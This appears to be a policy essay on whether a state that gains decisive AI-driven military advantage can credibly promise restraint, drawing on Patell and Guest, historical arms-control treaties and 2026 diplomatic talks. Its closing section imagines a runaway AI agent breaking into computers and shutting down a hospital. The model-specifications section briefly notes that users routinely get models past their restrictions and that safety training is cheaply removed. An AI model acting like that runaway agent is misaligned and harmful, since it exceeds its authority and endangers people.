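A state that gains overwhelming advantage might not remain the kind of state its supporters wanted to win. In the second century BC, the Greek historian Polybius admired Rome because its consuls, senate and assemblies could check each other, an idea that *The Enlightened Absolutists* applies to the control of advanced AI. Within about a hundred years, Rome had no foreign equal, and the danger to the republic came from its own generals. Julius Caesar conquered Gaul with an army more loyal to him than to the senate, and in 49 BC he led part of it into Italy and took over the republic.

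Amadori and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a state that wins an AI race could remain internally stable. Plotters who commanded obedient machines would not need to win over an army, as Caesar had to. A coup and economic hegemony may also make each other more likely. Forethought points out that plotters who had seized the American government with obedient AI could order companies not to sell technology abroad, which an elected government would find hard to do.

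In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that AI could threaten free societies in two ways. It could make the state so good at surveillance and control that it becomes a "despotic Leviathan", or it could make companies and other groups so powerful that the state is too weak to govern. Fear of either outcome might push a government towards the other. For example, a government might nationalise AI companies to stop them from becoming more powerful than itself.

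Racing makes these dangers harder to manage. In ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, the researcher Tom Davidson warns that AI could compress decades of technological change into a few years, faster than democratic institutions can respond. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that centralising AI to beat China would give up a democracy's main strength, because authoritarian governments are better at centralisation and face no political consequences for it. Spreading control among many companies and agencies would make a coup harder but would also give spies more places to steal from.

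### Whether it matters which state dominates

Most people who want the United States to win think it obviously matters which state gains the advantage. In the late 1940s the United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs and paid to rebuild western Europe, while the Soviet Union, which had none, imposed Communist governments on much of eastern Europe. American voters and journalists eventually turned against the wars in Vietnam and Iraq, whereas someone who criticises the Chinese government's foreign policy in Beijing risks prison. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose a race, agree that American dominance would be preferable, as long as the United States stayed liberal and democratic.

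That condition is hard to guarantee for long. If a dominant democracy had a 1 per cent chance each year of falling to a group that could not be removed, the chance of this happening would be about 39 per cent over 50 years and 63 per cent over a century. The 1 per cent is invented, but any steady yearly risk adds up over the long period that believers in permanent dominance have in mind. A dictatorship might become freer over the same period, but a dictator with an obedient army and no foreign rivals would be under little pressure to allow it.

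Democracies have also treated foreigners much worse than their own citizens. France was a democracy when it fought to keep Algeria from 1954 to 1962, and its army tortured prisoners on a large scale. French voters eventually accepted Algerian independence, after a long and expensive war that killed conscripted sons. An AI hegemon could spare its voters both the expense and the deaths, which would remove much of their reason to object.

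How a dominant state treated its own people would probably depend mostly on its constitution, but its treatment of people elsewhere would also depend on where they lived and what it wanted from them. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia in 1940 and deported tens of thousands of its people, so Estonians have good reason to prefer American power. A Guatemalan might reasonably want nobody to have that much power, because the United States helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government in 1954, and the civil war that began six years later killed about 200,000 people.

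## Whether a promise of restraint can be believed and checked

Guatemalans would have less to fear from a dominant United States if American leaders promised never to threaten another country's survival and people had good reason to believe them. Patell and Guest look for ways to make such a promise believable, mainly to keep rivals like China from starting a preventive war.

This would be restraint in how a government uses its advantage. Governments can also forgo the advantage itself, as they did with battleships in 1922 and missile defences in 1972. A promise about use is easier to make but harder to check, because satellites can photograph weapons but cannot show how a government intends to use them.

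Some Americans would call any such promise a concession to China. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would make it for its own safety, since a war with China would do the United States great harm even if it won.

### Why promises about future power are weak

In 1994 Boris Yeltsin promised that Russia would respect Ukraine's borders, and Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. By 2014 Russia had a different leader, Vladimir Putin, and a much stronger army, and it seized Crimea. Either change can lead a state to break its promise.

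Patell and Guest call the growth in strength the *power shift problem*, an extreme form of the commitment problem. Their *type shift problem* is that new leaders take over, or the same leaders change their aims. Overwhelming power may itself change people, and nobody in government has ever held this much, so a rival cannot tell from an official's record how that person would behave with it.

They study both problems with a model adapted from Fearon's work. In it, the rival decides whether to attack before the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a war, and the rival would lose 100 if the United States later trampled it. If the rival puts the chance of being trampled at *p*, its expected loss from waiting is 100 × *p*, so it attacks when *p* is above 10 per cent.

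Suppose the rival completely trusts the present American government but expects the advantage to arrive in 11 years, and thinks that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that power will pass to leaders who would abuse it. The chance of this happening within 11 years is about 10.5 per cent, which is high enough for the rival to attack despite its trust in the present government. If the loss from war were 50 instead of 10, the rival would wait unless the chance was above half.

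### Four ways to make a promise expensive

Governments can try to show they are sincere by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost, which they take from the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Kind of cost | When the United States pays | Example | Effect on a government that means to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public vow that voters and allies would hold it to | Deters it if the penalty is larger than the gain |
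| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI follow its rules | None, because a cheat would pay too |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a military base abroad | None, for the same reason |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Computer chips that a third country holds | Deters it if the deposit is larger than the gain |

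A government cannot show that its promise of restraint is honest here by paying a sunk cost. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 50 by dominating China, and war still costs each side 10. An honest government would pay at most 10 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 60, because it would also gain 50 later. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore deter the honest one too.

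A penalty or deposit of 60 would work better. The aggressive government would gain 50 by trampling China but lose 60, so it would keep its promise, and China would not need to know which kind of government it faced. But if AI raised the gain from 50 to 500, the government would break its promise and forfeit the 60.

In one version of the model, China can also infer that a government is aggressive from its refusal to accept a large penalty for trampling. An aggressive government might fear that if it left its advantage unused, China would catch up and become a threat, so it might prefer to fight early rather than accept the penalty.

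Breaking a public promise rarely brings a penalty this large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained from it. Other countries usually punish a country that breaks its word by refusing to deal with it later, but a state with overwhelming power might not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think it would still lose something, because its leaders might prefer a prosperous and admired country to one that ruled by fear. They doubt this would be enough by itself.

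### Removing the option to attack

A *foreclosure guarantee* would make trampling impossible or very difficult, so nobody would have to rely on a leader's intentions. The United States could build AI that could not do what trampling requires, such as design revolutionary weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. Or it could build AI that had these abilities but always refused to use them to threaten another country's survival.

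One way to try this is through *model specifications*, documents that set out how developers want their AI to behave. In the UN Charter and the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China, the United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty. Developers could write the same principle into their specifications and train their models to follow it.

Training a model to refuse certain requests would be a useful signal but far from a guarantee, because users often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent. Anyone who has a copy of a model's internal parameters can also cheaply remove this training. Even a model that always refused those requests might help with ordinary research that someone later used to build a weapon. If AI systems design their successors, each generation would also have to pass the restriction on to the next.

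A restriction that lasted through many generations of AI would also be dangerous because it would work only if developers could not correct an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong. A government could use the same technique to lock in principles much worse than respect for sovereignty.

Rivals would also have to check that the American systems they knew about could not or would not overpower them, and that there were no secret systems. The first check is difficult if American companies want to hide how their models work. The second might require inspectors to account for most of the computing power in the United States.

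Some engineers have proposed chips with built-in devices that would enforce agreed limits on what AI can do. These chips might help, but developing them could take several more years.

### Limits set by a company

A dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic in early 2026 tested whether a developer can restrain its own government. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted most military uses but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Officials said they did not intend to use Claude for either, but refused to let a supplier set limits on the armed forces.

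On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. It said the agreement respected similar limits, although the terms let the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings were split.

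This would do little to reassure a Chinese official. Neither of Anthropic's exceptions protected foreign countries. American officers could have used Claude to plan an attack on China's nuclear forces without breaking either rule, as long as they approved every shot themselves. The government also fought hard for the freedom to do things it said it had no plans to do, and it had another supplier the same day.

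The dispute was public, which would help make a promise of restraint believable. If a developer's rules protected other countries and the government demanded that it remove them, a public quarrel would warn those countries. Anthropic also risked a contract worth up to $200 million, which is good evidence that the company meant what it said. But this doesn't show whether the state would keep a promise of restraint, which is what a rival needs to know.

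### What American law could add

Laws could bind every supplier as well as the government. Patell and Guest suggest that the government write down how its agencies may use AI, have auditors check whether safeguards have been removed, and limit how many people can use models that lack safeguards. It could also appoint military leaders with a record of respect for other countries' sovereignty, though their successors might think differently. Regular meetings with rivals would help a little, because each new set of leaders could repeat the promise.

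The most important change would be to give Congress more control over a first strike. Presidents have often used limited force without asking Congress, reporting to it within 48 hours and stopping within 60 days. Several bills would have required more consultation, but Congress would have to word such a law carefully. A 2014 bill covered combat operations by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. It might not have covered an AI-run attack on China's missile launchers, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

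Covert action is an even larger gap. A president normally has to tell the congressional intelligence committees before covert action begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight senior members. The president can also delay the report and explain later. Patell and Guest would replace the vague requirement to report "in a timely fashion" with a fixed deadline. They would also stop the Secretary of War from hiding AI-derived weapons from most members of the committees that oversee defence and intelligence.

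These reforms might frighten a rival. If Congress suddenly passed a law on AI weapons capable of a first strike, Chinese analysts might conclude that the United States was about to build them. They also have little reason to expect a president to wait for Congress. American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 without congressional approval, and Trump did not seek it before American forces captured Maduro.

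### Deposits, locks and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also discuss three more speculative mechanisms, which they think the United States is very unlikely to accept today. The first is *escrow*, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them over the internet. If the United States trampled a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

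The deposit would have to be large enough to matter to a state that AI had made very rich. Patell and Guest suggest adding to it as the American economy grows, or depositing prized historical artefacts, because AI could not make more of them. Even a precious deposit may not secure a promise. In 1526 Francis I of France left his two sons with Emperor Charles V as security for a peace treaty, and broke the treaty within months. An aggressive United States might also take its deposit back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at once, because the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival.

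The second mechanism is what the engineer Eric Drexler called an *active shield*, a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Rivals would have to be sure that such weapons made up most of the American arsenal. The software would also have to recognise an attack correctly, even if American officers faked one to unlock their weapons or an enemy hid a real one to keep them locked.

A simpler lock could disable a missile that entered forbidden airspace, since the missile would only have to track its own location. But a nuclear missile that could never enter Chinese airspace would be useless for retaliation against China, so this lock would suit only weapons that the United States did not need for deterring China.

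The third mechanism is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts the power to military data centres after an American first strike. Patell and Guest compare it to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 and the sanctions returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that an automatic penalty can still depend on governments to enforce it.

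### How much reassurance a rival needs

Patell and Guest conclude that a promise of restraint is hard to make credible if everyone is sure that the United States alone will get powerful new capabilities, and that doing so might take both major policy changes and technical breakthroughs. But they think a rival is more likely to be uncertain whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether it would use it to trample others. In that case, American leaders would only have to reduce the rival's fear enough to prevent an attack.

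The table shows how much difference this makes. It uses the earlier figures for the losses from war and defeat, so the rival attacks if the overall chance of being trampled is above 10 per cent. The percentages are invented, and each applies only if the conditions to its left hold.

| Decisive advantage is possible | The United States gets it | It would trample the rival | Overall chance | What the rival does |
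|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Certain | 40 per cent | 40 per cent | Attacks, unless reassurance cuts the 40 per cent to 10 |
| 60 per cent | 60 per cent | 40 per cent | 14 per cent | Attacks, unless reassurance cuts the 40 per cent to about 28 |
| 40 per cent | 40 per cent | 40 per cent | 6 per cent | Waits |

A promise of restraint may not have to last forever. If China expected to catch up in five years, it would need to trust the United States for only those five years.

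This finding is encouraging, but it also implies that reassurance will be hardest when it matters most, because as AI improves, rivals may become more certain that a decisive advantage is possible.

Other researchers would rely less on an American promise. Mazarr wants restraint to be mutual, which might win support more easily in Washington. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to have a more resilient AI industry, to be able to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, and to keep its options open however AI develops. A state with good defences of this kind would need to trust its rival less.

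Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen also make a case for restraint in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, but they mean a grand strategy of using power sparingly. A United States with fewer commitments abroad would have fewer reasons to threaten China. It would also protect countries like Estonia less, and a later president could reverse the policy.

### Treaties that capped superiority

After the First World War the United States could have built a larger navy than anyone else. Instead, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington in 1921 by offering to scrap 30 large American warships, either built or under construction. The resulting treaty set a ratio of 5:5:3 for the battleships and battlecruisers of the United States, Britain and Japan, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Britain and the United States also agreed not to build new fortifications in much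 of the western Pacific, which made Japan safer with its smaller fleet.

The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build in a large shipyard, so rivals would probably have had time to respond if a government cheated. All five governments also wanted to save money. The navies competed in cruisers instead, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number. Some governments broke even the size limit. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* needed repairs at Gibraltar after an explosion, and the British found that it was well over the permitted weight.

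The battleship limits ended because many Japanese officers who had always resented their country's lower ratio gained influence after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. Japan gave notice in 1934 and was free of the limits at the end of 1936. This change in Japan was a type shift, and the two years' warning Japan had to give shows how a treaty can protect against one.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted longer. From 1972 it allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two small missile-defence sites each, and from 1974 only one. Each side monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. A nationwide defence needed enormous radars, which took years to build. In 1983 American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government denied any breach for six years, then admitted it and dismantled the radar.

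The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. It wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, and Russia was by then too weak to do much in response. The treaty had held while both sides expected an unlimited race in missiles and defences to be expensive and pointless, but the United States had less reason to stay once it had become much stronger than Russia.

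### What states could count for AI

A treaty on AI would need something as visible as a battleship or a radar.

| What a treaty could limit | What a rival could check | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Sales records, because very few companies make them | Smuggled chips, and better software that needs fewer of them |
| Data centres | Size, cooling and power use | What the computers are doing, and work spread over many small sites |
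| Deployed weapons | Ships, interceptors, launchers and large drones | New software in old weapons |
| AI in nuclear command | Official rules and perhaps joint exercises | Whether officers simply approve what the software recommends |

Limits on chips and data centres would come closest to capping superiority in AI, but small inspection errors would matter more than they did for ships. The Washington treaty left the United States with 18 battleships, and 2 per cent of that fleet is less than one ship. If a country declared 10 million AI chips and inspectors missed 2 per cent, it could have 200,000 hidden chips, twice as many as one of the largest AI clusters in the world had in 2024.

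The two countries would also have to agree on a ratio. Some estimates give the United States ten times as much computing power as China. If the United States has 100 units and China has 10, they could reach a ratio of 5:3 by cutting the American total to about 17 or raising the Chinese total to 60. American companies would fight the cut, and China could grow that much quickly only if the United States sold it the chips that it now restricts. In 1921 Hughes gave up ships that taxpayers did not want to pay for, but investors now expect large profits from data centres.

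Limits on interceptors or on sensors that track submarines would be narrower than limits on AI itself, and easier to agree on because they would not restrict commercial AI. They would protect each country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons without requiring either to give up a lead in AI. But if a new ability came from software, a government could break the limits within weeks, and its rivals would not get the warning they get from seeing ships under construction.

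Some contributors to the collection from Perry World House and RAND propose an "AI cartel" as an alternative to traditional arms control. The cartel would separate military applications from civilian ones. A few leading states might find it easier to trust each other than 190 states would, but the other states would have reason to call the cartel a monopoly.

### Where the talks stand

No treaty or agreement in force in December 2026 limits how much military superiority a state may gain through AI. Most current talks concern how states use military AI.

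| Text or talks | Latest step | Does it limit advantage? | Does it limit conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolutions on military AI | Informal exchange in June 2026 | No | Only by affirming existing law |
| General Assembly resolution on nuclear command | Vote in December 2025 | No | It demands human control but does not bind states |
| Summit on responsible military AI | Declaration of February 2026 | No | Voluntary principles |
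| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Two more years of work, agreed in November 2026 | Only if it bans some autonomous weapons | Perhaps |
| Biden-Xi statement | November 2024 | No | Yes, on decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| US-China AI dialogue | Agreement of September 2026 | No | Not yet |

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, in December 2024 with the support of the United States. A year later it adopted a second, 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. This time the United States voted against, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. China neither voted against it nor abstained.

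Resolution 80/58 asked states only to continue their discussions. They met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, and *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls this the first such meeting under UN auspices. The resolution told UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, to send a factual summary to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

On the day it adopted resolution 80/58, the Assembly also demanded, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, although all three had already said that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They probably accept the principle but do not want the Assembly to tell them how to run their nuclear forces.

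The third summit on responsible military AI met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration, which has no legal force. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it, although both had endorsed the first summit's statement in The Hague in 2023.

The talks on autonomous weapons have got further. In October 2026, 163 states supported a First Committee resolution calling for negotiations, up from 156 for a similar text in 2025. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, reported that the 2025 text warned of "the risk of an emerging arms race". An expert group had also agreed on possible elements of an instrument. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged states to turn these into a binding protocol within a year.

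The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November and gave the experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a decision. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed new rules that about 100 countries supported.

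Even a strong protocol would leave most military uses of AI unrestricted, because it would cover only weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that a person can make those decisions for a remotely operated drone. A state could therefore obey the protocol while using AI to track submarines, plan a disarming strike and guide officers who approved each shot.

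The one recent UN text against AI monopoly has the opposite limitation, because it expressly excludes military uses. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved this Russian draft, which warns against letting a few companies and states monopolise AI. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), 79 states voted for it, 57 voted against and 42 abstained, and the full Assembly was to consider it in December.

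In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China can check what happens inside the other's command system, but each has its own reasons to keep this promise, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. The agreement does not stop either country from using AI to find the other's nuclear weapons.

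Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin talks on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. In September they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the next exchange was due in November. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording.

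The incident channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on when to notify each other. He thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason for notification. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He points out that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

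The channel could prevent a war that neither side wanted by letting an American official explain within minutes that a runaway agent had shut down a Chinese hospital by accident. China would have to decide whether to believe the explanation, and a history of honest reports about smaller incidents would help.
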